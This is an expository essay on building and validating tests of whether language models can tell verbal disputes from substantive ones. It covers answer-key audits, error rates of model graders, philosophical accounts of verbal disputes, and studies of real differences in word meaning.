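Simulated parties in a test need to be checked too. In IoA-Suite, they gave their usual answer about 97% of the time. Liu and colleagues also shuffled the questions and answer options, and the result, whether the two participants disagreed, stayed the same for 93.6% of IoA-Prober-8B's questions and 92.7% of GPT-5.4's. Overall F1 scores changed little, rising by 0.2 points for IoA-Prober-8B and falling by 1.4 for GPT-5.4. But the result changed for about one question in fifteen, which matters if Anna and Ben are asked only one probe question.

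Steady answers can still be wrong, as when a model playing Anna always applies Ben's definition.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar gap in model judges. Two small, older models each scored 300 short answers three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave an answer the same score all three times in 97.3% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 92.3%. But their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average score from nine people, where 1 would be a perfect match. The people's own scores correlated at 0.967 on average, so the answers differed enough to rank. LLaMA's scores were also too high by 23 points out of 100, and Qwen's by 10.

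To check accuracy, a tester needs questions with known answers. The train item supplies some, because each definition gives a verdict on all four combinations of a true or false statement and a speaker who believes or disbelieves it. The simulated Anna and Ben should get all eight verdicts right in several stories. Small error rates add up, because if each party applies its definition correctly 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on only about 90% of the questions.

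### An audit of keys from four sources

Wu and Xiao checked their answer keys more directly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 20 questions from each of the four sources, using the source material but not the stored key.

| Source | Both supported the key | They chose another answer, or different ones | Only one found a supported answer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic vocabulary | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
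| Contracts | 13 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Reddit glossaries | 3 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| Exchange documentation | 5 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key on only one of 80 questions. Far more often, at least one model found that the source didn't settle the question.

These counts are not error rates for the keys, because Wu and Xiao deliberately drew half of the Reddit questions from a set on which their methods disagreed, and the models saw only excerpts of the long documents. With 20 questions per source, chance could explain the difference between the synthetic vocabulary and the contracts, but not the larger differences between the synthetic vocabulary and the other two sources.

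One of the researchers then answered 27 of the 80 questions without seeing the keys, and could choose an answer for only 11. After checking the keys against the sources, Wu and Xiao judged that 10 keys were right, 3 were borderline, and the other 14 questions were either defective or impossible to settle. Most of the 27 were questions on which the models had disagreed, so the share of bad questions among all 80 is probably lower. Among the defective questions, one had only the letters A to D as its options. Another treated removing something as compulsory when the contract only allowed it. A third had a key that listed user guides among the rights a contract withheld, although the contract expressly granted them.

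The synthetic keys probably held up best because Wu and Xiao had decided what each word meant before anyone used it. A Reddit community never made such a decision, and its glossary may not cover the case in a question. An author who assigns definitions to Anna and Ben has the same advantage. Errors are still possible, since Wu and Xiao had to drop two synthetic questions whose source text conflicted with the definition. The word-matching rule also solved the synthetic questions most often, so a question with a correct key can still be a poor one.

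### When a model grades the replies

Suppose a model says of Anna and Ben, "This may be a semantic disagreement. People often understand words differently, so it could help to define your terms." This reply would fit almost any argument, so it should earn credit only for noticing that the disagreement may be about meaning. A model grader that can see the answer key may connect "define your terms" with "lie", the word the key names, and also give credit for locating the mismatch.

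Several studies have found mistakes of this sort. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), most disagreements between a model judge and people came from superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a real case. An assistant that had to keep its instructions hidden rightly refused to reveal a secret key, but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passed the response because the assistant had refused.

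*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports the closest measurement. Zhu built short science answers that each contained some of ten required claims. About 65% of the missing claims were replaced by near misses, which were sentences on the same subject that said something else. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present. If it accepted missing claims only where there was a near miss, it accepted roughly 16% of the near misses. When grading answers about disputes, a vague remark about semantics is a near miss for the right diagnosis.

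Some model graders are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model that graded answers to legal questions accepted 3% of the answers that people had marked incorrect, but rejected 15% of those they had marked correct. Some of the rejected answers were right but not specific enough for the grader. Testers therefore need to measure both kinds of error for the grader they use.

Judges can also be about as accurate as people. Peng and colleagues collected 2,458 yes-or-no requirements and had people settle the right answer to each. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met requirements that a judge accepts and the share of unmet ones that it rejects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on research reports, where human annotators averaged 94.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on records of coding work, where human annotators averaged 90.5%. But balanced accuracy doesn't show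 which way a judge errs. Haiku's two rates in Zhu's study also average about 95%, although nearly all of its mistakes were giving undeserved credit.

Peng and colleagues left out requirements that combined several conditions, and a key for disputes should do the same. For the train item, a grader can answer four separate questions: whether the reply names "lie", gives a sense that fits Anna, gives one that fits Ben, and matches each sense to the right person. The grader should quote the words that justify each mark. Zhu recommends reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each line of the checklist, because errors concentrate in a few lines. In that study, 5 of 130 lines produced 25 of the 85 errors.

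### Measuring agreement with people

To measure these rates, people grade a sample of replies without seeing the model's grades. The sample needs plenty of bad replies, and the tester can write some, such as the vague one above, one that swaps Anna's and Ben's senses, and one that attributes the dispute to the word "told". Even if the grader accepts none of 50 bad replies, its true rate of wrong acceptance could be as high as about 6%.

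Simple agreement can be misleading. If people credit 90 of 100 replies and the grader credits all 100, they agree 90% of the time, though the grader has distinguished nothing. Cohen's kappa, which *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses to compare judges with people, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example both are 0.9, so κ is 0. Pairs of people in *Judge's Verdict* had an average κ of 0.801, which is a reasonable target for a grader.

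Kappa can also be low when people largely agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators ranked the systems in the same order, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 to 0.14 because almost all their ratings were near the top of the scale. A sample with similar numbers of good and bad replies avoids this problem. The model judges in that study agreed with one another more than with the people, so checking one model's grades against another's does not replace human grading.

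It also matters who the human graders are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model judge's scores with those of two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the scores of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. For disputes, the human graders need to understand the difference between a verbal and a substantive dispute. The campers who called James's answer a "shuffling evasion" would presumably have marked a correct diagnosis as wrong.

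Once the error rates are known, a tester can correct the scores, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Let a be the share of good replies that the grader accepts and b the share of bad ones. If the true success rate is θ, the grader will on average report

p = aθ + b(1 − θ), which gives θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

With Haiku's rates (a = 0.999 and b = 0.104), a model that really locates 30% of mismatches would appear to locate about 37%, while one that locates 80% would appear to locate 82%, so the lenient grader raises the weaker model's score more. The correction assumes that b is the same for every model, but a model that often gives vague replies will probably get more undeserved credit than one that makes clear mistakes. Estimating b separately for each model is safer.

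### Acceptance checklist

1. At least two people who had not seen the key gave the recorded diagnosis for the recorded reason.
2. Readers who banned the key term found no residual dispute missing from the key.
3. A model from another family reached the same diagnosis without the key, or a person resolved the difference.
4. Across the whole test, models that saw only part of each item did no better than chance.
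5. The diagnosis still holds after changes to the names, order and wording.
6. Any simulated parties gave the right verdicts on cases with known answers.
7. The tester has measured how often the grader wrongly gives and wrongly refuses each mark, using vague replies as well as clear ones, and reports who the human graders were.

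## Arguments over whether planted mismatches resemble philosophical disputes

An answer key can pass every check and still describe a dispute that is very different from a philosophical one. Anna and Ben argue about a timetable for half a minute, whereas philosophers have argued about free will for centuries, and many have read their opponents' books.

### The case for resemblance

The train item meets the definitional criterion, which Chalmers accepts as sufficient for a dispute to be verbal, so it is as much a verbal dispute as any that philosophers have had.

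Some philosophical disputes seem to have the same structure as the planted mismatches. In the philosophy of language, people argue about which properties of words are "semantic". One party uses the term for properties that an expression has by convention, and another uses it for properties that help make a statement true or false. Only the first party calls the contrast between "and" and "but" semantic, because it is conventional but makes no difference to truth. What "I" refers to does make a difference to truth but changes with the speaker, so it is semantic only for the second party. In the same way, Anna calls Sue's statement a lie but not Max's, and Ben does the reverse.

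Chalmers uses physicalism, roughly the view that everything depends on the physical, as an example. Janice Dowell holds a version on which everything depends on the properties in a completed physics, whatever those turn out to be. Jessica Wilson's version adds that these properties must not be mental. Once the word "physicalism" is banned, Chalmers finds it hard to name any substantive disagreement left between them.

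Philosophy also has control disputes. A dispute over whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens, may be verbal or substantive. Chalmers suggests that J.J.C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may agree about how much moral responsibility determinism allows, and differ only over whether that much is enough for "free will". P.F. and Galen Strawson seem to disagree about how much responsibility it allows. The two pairs argue over the same sentence, just as Anna and Ben do in the verbal and substantive versions of the train item. In both settings, one can tell the disputes apart by banning the key term and checking whether any disagreement remains.

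Another argument for using planted disputes concerns trust. If a model can't diagnose a six-line quarrel between two people with simple definitions, nobody has a reason to rely on its opinion of the dispute between Smart and Pereboom. It might still get that dispute right, since it may have been trained on Chalmers's paper. This is another reason to use planted disputes, because a model can't recall their answers from training. However, a model's success on the easy cases doesn't show that it can be trusted on the hard ones.

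### Words that nobody can define

Ishmael and Linnaeus disagree about whether the whale is a fish, but neither needs a definition of "fish". In a planted item, by contrast, each party has a one-sentence definition of the disputed term. The model can solve the item by finding a one-sentence definition that would produce each party's verdicts, but for many philosophical terms such definitions may not exist.

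The definitions that philosophers do offer can also mislead. Cohnitz imagines two people who both use "bachelor" for unmarried men but describe their own usage badly. One believes the word means any man, and the other believes it means any unmarried person. They mean the same thing by the word despite their different definitions, and they could discover this by comparing their reactions to particular cases. A model that had learned from planted items to compare definitions would report a mismatch that doesn't exist.

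Cohnitz discusses an example from the philosopher Jeffrey Goodman in which Greta thinks free will is incompatible with determinism and Hanna thinks the two are compatible. Greta offers the kleptomaniac as a counterexample to Hanna's theory, but Hanna thinks the same case confirms it. Goodman thinks they can still communicate about free will. Cohnitz asks how they could make progress if they can't agree on what counts as a counterexample, and suspects that they apply "free" differently at a level that neither theory captures.

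The best reply is that a planted mismatch doesn't have to consist of definitions. An author can plant two patterns of verdicts instead, as Schoenegger and colleagues did when they trained two copies of a model on different labels. This fits recent theories of meaning quite well. For Cohnitz, the relevant meaning of a word is a function from each possible scenario to the things the word applies to in that scenario. Kocurek, in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, uses a similar function but allows gaps, so someone may have decided that a grilled cheese is a sandwich and that soup isn't, but have no view about burritos. Two people can then have a wholly verbal disagreement about whether Pluto is a planet while both are undecided about Ceres.

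An answer key could mark some cases "undecided" and contain no definitions. The lack of definitions is therefore a problem for the existing items, and authors can fix it.

### Speakers who defer to a shared meaning

Anna and Ben are both right under their own private definitions. The campers in Chalmers's second squirrel case all defer to common usage instead. Their dispute is still verbal, but one side is wrong, like the German who misread "billion".

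*From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement* (De Brabanter and Leclercq, 2013) distinguishes three forms of deference, which differ in what speakers regard as the legitimate source of the shared meaning. Deference matters for philosophy because someone who asks "What is knowledge?" usually wants an account of what everyone calls "knowledge", not of a private notion.

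Eli Hirsch proposed a criterion that handles such cases. He considers two communities, one where everyone uses the disputed word as the first party does and one where everyone uses it as the second party does. The dispute is verbal if the parties, interpreting both languages correctly, would agree that each speaks the truth in their own. "The man goes round the squirrel" is true in the language of a community that goes by compass positions and false in the language of one that goes by the animal's front and back. Deference no longer causes trouble, because each camper now defers to people who talk the same way.

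Whether planted mismatches resemble philosophical disputes depends largely on what makes an interpretation correct. Dahlberg (2016), in *Diagnosing Verbal Disputes*, explains that Hirsch relies on a principle of charity, which favours interpretations that make people's assertions true or at least reasonable. Under this principle, an interpretation should fit both how people regularly use a word and how they correct themselves. If someone regularly says "elephant" when elephants are around, it would be uncharitable to decide that the word means apples and that the speaker keeps mistaking elephants for them. But if someone shouts "flying pig", looks again, sees a rocket shaped like a pig and takes the remark back, the charitable interpretation is that the first remark was false.

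Chalmers objects that the criterion misses some verbal disputes. In his version of Sue's case, one person says that Sue lied and later takes it back. This person had the ordinary concept of lying all along and applied it carelessly, without deferring to anyone. A whole community of such people would also change their minds on reflection, so the criterion seems to count the dispute as substantive, even though the parties agree on everything that Sue did and believed.

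Under Hirsch's criterion, the train item is therefore verbal only if Anna would stand by her verdict after thinking it over. Her private notes should record whether she would, and whether she would defer to a dictionary. Adding two lines to an item is enough to make it about deference.

Even complete notes may not settle whether a dispute is verbal. Suppose two people both intend to use "planet" however the International Astronomical Union defines it, and they agree on all the facts about Pluto's orbit. One thinks the definition requires a planet to have cleared its orbit of other large objects, and the other thinks it doesn't. On one account Kocurek offers, a disagreement is verbal whenever the parties have different meanings in mind, so this one is wholly verbal. On the other, a disagreement is verbal only when the parties have different plans for using the word. This one is then wholly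 factual, because they have the same plan and disagree about what the astronomers decided. Kocurek sees merit in both accounts and declines to choose.

If the answer key allows only one label, whoever writes it has to choose between the two accounts. Asking what would settle the dispute avoids this choice, because looking up the definition would settle it on either account.

### Disputants who know each other's definitions

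Cohnitz writes, "You cannot talk past one another and know it." Philosophers publish their definitions and criticise one another's in print, so if they still disagree, it would be odd to tell them that they have been using a word in two senses. In a planted dispute, by contrast, Anna and Ben would be glad to learn this and would stop arguing.

Kocurek describes an extreme case in which two gods, Yahya and Nadia, know every fact about Pluto and about how people use "planet". Yahya says that Pluto is a planet and Nadia, citing the astronomers, says that it isn't. They can keep disagreeing because Yahya doesn't care about the official definition. Kocurek calls this dispute wholly verbal, since it is only about how to use a word, but not *merely* verbal. A merely verbal dispute rests on a confusion, as when one person says that a friend went to the bank, meaning a financial bank, and another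 denies it, meaning a riverbank.

One reply uses Cohnitz's point about bachelors. If people can be wrong about what they mean, then a philosopher who knows an opponent's published definition may still not know what the opponent means. Greta and Hanna could each have read everything the other wrote. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, is more cautious and says that anyone who accuses careful writers of talking past each other has a heavy burden of proof.

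Chalmers would reply that only the word is left to argue about, and he compares two disputes that are normally pointless. If someone offered a prize that depended on physicalism being Dowell's thesis and not Wilson's, anyone could find out who wins by studying how people use the word "physicalism". But if the path of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on the exact position of some particle, studying usage would not help settle a disagreement about that position.

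This reply may justify calling such disputes verbal, but it does not make them resemble Anna and Ben's dispute. The train item tests whether a model can detect a misunderstanding, and Yahya and Nadia do not misunderstand each other. An author could write a dispute like theirs by letting both parties see both definitions, but would then have to give them some reason to keep arguing.

Sometimes only the audience misunderstands a dispute. Cohnitz considers a reading of the dispute between Rudolf Carnap and W.V. Quine over ontology, the study of what exists. On this reading, both thought that we find out what exists by seeing what our best science refers to. They differed only over whether to call this "ontology", which Carnap thought was a bad idea and Quine thought was harmless. If both men knew this, neither was confused, but many later philosophers came to believe that Quine had rescued something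 Carnap had attacked. Cohnitz would not call that a verbal dispute, because the parties were not misled. But a model that reads the exchange as an overhearer can make the same mistake as those later philosophers. An author could plant a case of this kind by writing in the notes that both parties know they agree.

### Disputes over what a word should mean

People often keep arguing because they want a word to have one meaning rather than another. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation. As Kocurek explains their idea, people can negotiate a word's meaning just by using the word. Instead of saying, "We should define 'planet' so that it includes Pluto," Yahya can say, "Pluto is a planet," and hope that the usage catches on.

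In a higher-stakes example from Knoll, two people argue about whether a married man can sexually harass his spouse. They may know that they use "sexual harassment" differently and agree on what happens in some marriages. But each thinks the other's usage is the wrong one to adopt, and explaining the two senses would not change that.

A negotiation over what a word should mean can be worded exactly like a merely verbal dispute, and the method of elimination doesn't separate the two very well. Chalmers asks the parties to state their disagreement without using or *mentioning* the banned term. This rules out "We should call that harassment" as well as "That is harassment", so a negotiation over the word disappears just as a merely verbal dispute does. Chalmers recognizes that questions about what words ought to mean can be substantive. He discusses them under Charles Peirce's phrase "the ethics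 of terminology" and thinks the astronomers' argument over Pluto was one of them. The argument about free will might be another. Someone could want to reserve "free will" for an ability people have, because the term helps us judge actions, while someone else could want to reserve it for one they lack, because belief in free will supports harsh punishment.

These negotiations can be pointless too. Knoll observes that if both sides have equally good reasons, there may be no fact about which meaning to prefer, and the parties could adopt either. Kocurek adds that deciding how to use a word differs from judging how people should use it. Yahya might admit that the astronomers' definition is better for everyone but keep the old one because he learned it at school. He and Nadia would then agree about what "planet" should mean but still call different things planets.

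The test's answer key should therefore also record whether each party wants to follow existing usage or change it, and the dialogue should contain some sign of this. If Anna said, "If we don't call that a lie, nobody will bother to check a timetable," she would be giving a reason for her usage. The right repair would then be to compare the reasons for each definition. A model that answered "You just mean different things by 'lie'" would not address what she cares about.

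### What rival accounts require of an item

Philosophers disagree about what a verbal dispute is. Carrie Jenkins's definition, which is based on divergent uses of words, also requires the dispute to be sincere. Inga Vermeulen, whose account Kocurek describes, requires each party to believe wrongly that the other rejects what he or she means. Brendan Balcerak Jackson (2014), in *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness*, treats mere verbalness as a defect in a conversation. On his definition, as Kocurek reports it, the parties are not giving conflicting answers to any question under discussion. The train item satisfies all of these accounts, but each of them gives the author something further to write down:

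| Account | What makes the dispute verbal | What the author should record |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins | The parties are sincere and don't disagree about the subject | That neither is joking or playing devil's advocate |
| Vermeulen | Each wrongly thinks that the other rejects what he or she means | What each thinks the other means |
| Balcerak Jackson | They give no conflicting answers to a question under discussion | Which question each is answering |
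| Cohnitz | They feel that they disagree, and would stop if someone separated senses that both can grasp | That both can understand both senses |
| Kocurek | Adopting either party's sense would end the disagreement | Each party's verdict in each sense |

Cohnitz reports that Jenkins's requirement of sincerity excludes two actors who argue on stage. It could exclude planted disputes too, since they resemble plays, especially when models speak the parts. The obvious reply is that the key describes the characters. Anna is sincere in the story, even though the model that voices her may have no opinion about Sue.

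Kocurek's account is the easiest to apply mechanically. It represents each party by a set of situations that the party thinks possible and an interpretation of the words. A party accepts a sentence if it is true, on that interpretation, in all of those situations, and rejects it if it is true in none. For the train item, assuming that what Sue said was false, the sentence "What Sue told Tom was a lie" has these values:

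| | Sue was sincere | Sue knew the right time |
|---|---|---|
| In Anna's sense | True | True |
| In Ben's sense | False | True |

In the original version, both parties believe that Sue was sincere, so both are in the first column, with Anna in the top row and Ben in the bottom one. They would agree if either moved to the other's row, so the dispute is wholly verbal. In the partly verbal version, Anna thinks that Sue knew the right time, which puts her in the second column. The disagreement ends if Ben adopts Anna's sense of the word, but not if Anna adopts his. In the substantive version, they share a row from the start, so changing the sense of the word can't end the disagreement.

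The table can also help us find a case on which the accounts conflict. Suppose Anna and Ben keep their own definitions. Ben thinks that the train left at nine, as Sue said, and that she was sincere. Anna thinks that it left at ten and that Sue knew. They now disagree about whether Sue lied in either sense of "lie", so agreeing on a definition wouldn't end the dispute. Kocurek would call this dispute wholly factual, even though they use the word differently. Chalmers would call it partly verbal, because his description of partly verbal disputes includes cases where the parties disagree about both propositions the sentence expresses. An answer key gives the right result on either account if it marks the difference in meaning separately from the residual dispute, but not if it uses a single label.

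Knoll warns against judging a dispute by the words in it. Theodore Sider holds, roughly, that a question lacks substance if one of its words has several equally good candidate meanings that give it different answers. For example, the answer to "Is the pope a bachelor?" is yes if a bachelor is an unmarried man, and no if he must also be free to marry. But two people who both mean "unmarried man" can have a real dispute about this if one of them believes the pope has a wife. Conversely, people can have a merely verbal dispute about a substantive question, as with the German who misread "billion". Knoll allows that an ambiguous word is weak evidence of a verbal dispute. A model that treats such a word as proof will do well on the planted disputes and badly on controls with the same key term.

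The train item fits so many accounts partly because it combines two things that can occur separately. *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, a thesis from the University of St Andrews, distinguishes talking past each other, which depends on what speakers are trying to convey, from not really disagreeing, which depends on what they believe. Anna and Ben do both. On the reading that Cohnitz describes, Carnap and Quine didn't really disagree, but they didn't talk past each other either. People in a partly verbal dispute talk past each other but also really disagree. The thesis argues that both affect how the parties should proceed, so a test that always combines them can't show which one a model has recognised.

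### Concepts too basic to restate

An author could easily plant a verbal dispute about whether flies are conscious. One party would use "conscious" for any creature that can tell things in its surroundings apart, and the other only for creatures that can reflect on their own thoughts. The answer key would correctly label this as verbal, but the dispute would have little in common with the one that interests philosophers. Philosophers want to know whether there is anything it is like to be a fly, and both sides of their debate may use "conscious" in that sense.

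"Conscious" in this sense is one of Chalmers's bedrock concepts. His tentative list also includes some moral and epistemic uses of "ought", negation, existence, laws of nature, location, order in time, "I" and "now", and perhaps explanation.

Patterns of verdicts solved the problem with "fish", but they don't help here. If one community of thoughtful, well-informed people says that only humans are conscious, and another says that flies are too, Hirsch's principle of charity suggests that they mean different things, since both would then be right. Chalmers thinks this conclusion could be reasonable for an ordinary word but not for a bedrock concept, because people can share a bedrock concept and apply it very differently, and one of the communities may just be mistaken. A tester who trained two copies of a model to give different answers about flies would know exactly what had caused the disagreement,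 but that wouldn't show whether it was verbal.

Cohnitz thinks this treatment is too lenient on philosophers. Their disputes are usually about fundamental matters, so they could claim to have reached bedrock in almost any of them. Cohnitz adapts an example of Chalmers's in which humans and Martians look at a table with two apples on it. The humans count two objects, while the Martians count three because they also count the pair as an object. They could settle the matter by speaking of two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But suppose each side still insists that only its own count is right about what really exists. Cohnitz suggests that they may have two different primitive concepts of existence and be unable to acquire each other's. They would then be talking past each other, and no new vocabulary could fix this. Cohnitz calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. On Cohnitz's reading,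 Chalmers's method would classify the same dispute as substantive.

Nobody can plant a deep conceptual disagreement in the usual way, because to fill in the answer key, the author would have to state both concepts in words that they and the graders understand. If that is possible, people can learn to tell the concepts apart, and the disagreement isn't deep.

Words like "should" raise a related problem for metalinguistic negotiation. If two people are negotiating over what "should" should mean, it is unclear in whose sense of the second "should" they disagree. Both could accept that the word should have the first party's preferred meaning in the first party's sense of "should", and the second party's preferred meaning in the second party's sense. Kocurek avoids this problem by treating the dispute as a practical one about what to mean by "should", which the parties can have without agreeing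 on any norm. This works only if deciding what to do is different from judging what one should do, which philosophers also dispute.

### When the diagnosis is itself in dispute

Hirsch applies his criterion to an argument about how objects last through time. Perdurantists say a table is a succession of momentary tables, much as it is made of spatial parts. Endurantists say the whole table is present at every moment and there are no momentary tables. According to Hirsch, the two sides say these different things in exactly the same circumstances. A charitable interpreter should therefore take "There is a succession of momentary tables", in the perdurantists' language, to be true whenever "There is a table" is true in the endurantists'. Each side then speaks the truth in its own language, so the dispute is verbal.

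Dahlberg points out that an interpreter who charitably makes both sides' claims about tables true has to make their claims about their own dispute false, because both sides insist that they are not arguing about words. Dahlberg also argues that the two sides can't both be right about tables, because their dispute depends on other disagreements, such as what it takes to explain how an object changes. If those disagreements are substantive, so is the dispute about tables. If they are verbal, an assumption behind the claims that tables exist is wrong, and those claims are false.

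An answer key that labeled the original dispute verbal or substantive would again favor one side. It could instead require the conditional answer that the dispute is substantive if "exist" expresses a single basic concept that both sides share, and may well be verbal if it doesn't. That requirement is reasonable, but a model trained on the literature could repeat the answer without diagnosing the dispute.

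A test writer can respond to some of these objections by changing the items. The writer can leave out definitions, make the parties defer to a dictionary, show them each other's notes, or give them reasons to want a word to mean one thing. Each change makes an item harder to write but more like a philosophical dispute, and the writer still knows the answer. The objections about bedrock concepts and disputed diagnoses apply to any test with a fixed answer, because the writer would have to settle the philosophical question before writing the answer key.

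How serious this is depends on how much of philosophy it affects. Chalmers thinks that few disputes start at bedrock, but he expects that persistent use of his method would leave philosophers with only disputes that involve bedrock concepts and disputes about which concepts are bedrock. A fixed answer key could cover much of the work of reaching those disputes, but not the disputes themselves.

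## Evidence from disagreements that nobody planted

Anna and Ben use "lie" differently because an author wrote them that way. If people rarely mean different things by the same word in real life, the ability to diagnose the train dispute has little use outside the test. Researchers have looked for naturally occurring differences in several areas, beginning with the names of common animals.

### How much people differ over common words

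In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 Americans questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Half of them answered about animals and half about US politicians. Each person had one target, such as the finch, and compared it with all 36 pairs of nine other animals or politicians. Every question came up twice, and each time the person also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

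People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they weren't choosing at random. Marti and colleagues put agreement between different people at only 50% on average, and at 33% for one target. They conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. That can't be quite right, because if a share p of people choose the penguin, two of them give the same answer with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. The 33% must therefore measure something other than how often two people agree.

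The main result doesn't depend on that figure. Marti and colleagues grouped the people who answered about the same target, using a statistical method that balances keeping the number of groups small against having the members of each group answer alike. The method allows for people contradicting themselves 12% of the time. With up to 100 people per target, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

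A sample of this size will miss rare variants. To estimate the total, Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula from ecologists, who use it to work out how many species live in a place after catching only some of them. Its basic form is

Ŝ = S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member, and f₂ is the number with two. Many groups of one suggest that a larger sample would turn up more. For example, if 100 people fall into ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate is about 14. With a refined version of the formula, the estimates ranged from 6 to 50. Marti and colleagues sum this up as at least ten to thirty variants of meaning for even common nouns.

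In a second experiment, 16 people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others said which applied. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and don't have feathers, but disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The number of groups was similar to before, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians.

It is less clear that these groups differ in what they mean. Neither experiment asked participants whether something *is* a finch or a seal. Two people can disagree about whether seals are graceful and still apply "seal" to exactly the same animals, so they will never have a verbal dispute about whether some animal is a seal. The politicians are a clearer example, since people who see Donald Trump very differently all use the name for the same man. Marti and colleagues note that people who disagree about whether Trump is "interesting" may instead differ over what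 that word means.

*Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, a smaller study of 104 people, is more relevant because it found that people apply ordinary and political words to different sets of things. *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* suggests one reason people's similarity judgments differ. When asked whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a dolphin, some people relied more than others on what kind of thing each is, and they did the same with man-made objects. Ishmael and Linnaeus disagree in much this way about whether a whale is a fish.

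People's guesses about each other matter more for verbal disputes, because someone who wrongly assumes that others think the same way has no reason to ask what they mean. Unless more than about 80% of people agreed with them, Marti's participants expected roughly two-thirds to agree, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

People can easily clear up a disagreement about penguins by pointing at one. Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words* explains that this gets harder with abstract words such as "fairness" and "freedom", which philosophers argue about. Marti and colleagues suggest that differences in meaning may underlie many classic philosophical questions, but their experiments covered only animals and politicians.

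### Hidden disagreements in real meetings

Liu and colleagues tested their probe questions on 18 real working meetings with 43 participants in all. The meetings lasted 35 minutes on average and dealt mostly with research on machine learning, medical AI and software. The participants were already working together on what they discussed.

After each meeting, three models each read the transcript and wrote a set of questions. The participants answered all the questions separately, without knowing which model had written them. They then saw which questions they had answered differently, and each judged whether the difference was a genuine disagreement that the meeting had left unresolved. They could instead reply, for example, that the options made no real distinction or that the meeting had already dealt with the matter.

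IoA-Prober-8B found the most disagreements. The number per meeting depends on how many participants have to confirm one:

| Who must call the disagreement genuine | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | IoA-Prober-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one participant | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| A majority | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Every participant | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

IoA-Prober-8B wrote 55 questions that drew different answers. In 52 cases at least one participant called the difference genuine (2.89 per meeting), but in only 22 did all the participants agree that it was (1.22 per meeting). Liu and colleagues use the higher figure as their main result, arguing that a hidden disagreement may be recognisable only to the person whose view differs from the others'. But by this stage everyone had seen that their answers differed. If one person calls the difference genuine and another says the options meant the same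 thing, the case is doubtful, so 1.22 is the safer figure.

Asking about a detail can also create a difference that wasn't there before. People who have never thought about the detail still have to choose an option, so two people who choose differently may have had no view about it during the meeting.

However, the models probably missed many disagreements. GPT-5.4 merged the 116 cases that at least one participant had confirmed into 87 distinct disagreements. If it merged them correctly, at least 68 of the 87 were found by only one of the three models. By the ecologists' reasoning, so little overlap suggests that all three models missed many others.

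Some hidden disagreement therefore seems normal in meetings like these. The study can't show how common verbal disputes are, because it looked for disagreements that people had failed to notice.

### Comparing the planted and the real cases

Liu and colleagues sorted the planted mismatches in their test dialogues and the 116 confirmed cases from the meetings into six types:

| Type | What the people differ about | Planted | Real |
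|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a shared term means | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Referential | Which particular instance they are talking about | 15.8% | 2.6% |
| Criterial | What standard decides whether they have met a shared goal | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Scopal | How much a task includes | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| Presuppositional | Knowledge or decisions that one person takes for granted and the other doesn't share | 4.8% | 7.8% |
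| Procedural | How to carry out something they have agreed to do | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Other | | 0.2% | 2.6% |

They describe the two distributions as broadly similar. For definitional mismatches, this similarity is weak evidence, because their instructions largely fixed the planted share by requiring at least one of the roughly four mismatches in each dialogue to be definitional. In the meetings, 21 of the 116 cases were definitional, which is compatible with a true share of about 12% to 26%.

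Referential mismatches, like the one between Aidan and Evan over "the election", show the biggest relative difference among the six types. These are especially hard for models to detect, so the meetings may have contained more than the three that turned up. But if they had been as common in the meetings as in the planted dialogues, and the models had missed them at the same rate, they would have made up about 10% of the confirmed cases, not 2.6%. They may be rarer in meetings because people who already work together know which client or dataset the others have in mind.

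The number of these disagreements that are about words depends on where one draws the line between the types. The mismatch between the two railway offices could count as criterial, because they apply different standards of lateness, or as a difference in meaning, because they define "late" differently. If criterial cases count as differences in meaning, the share of disagreements about words in the real meetings rises from 18.1% to 50%.

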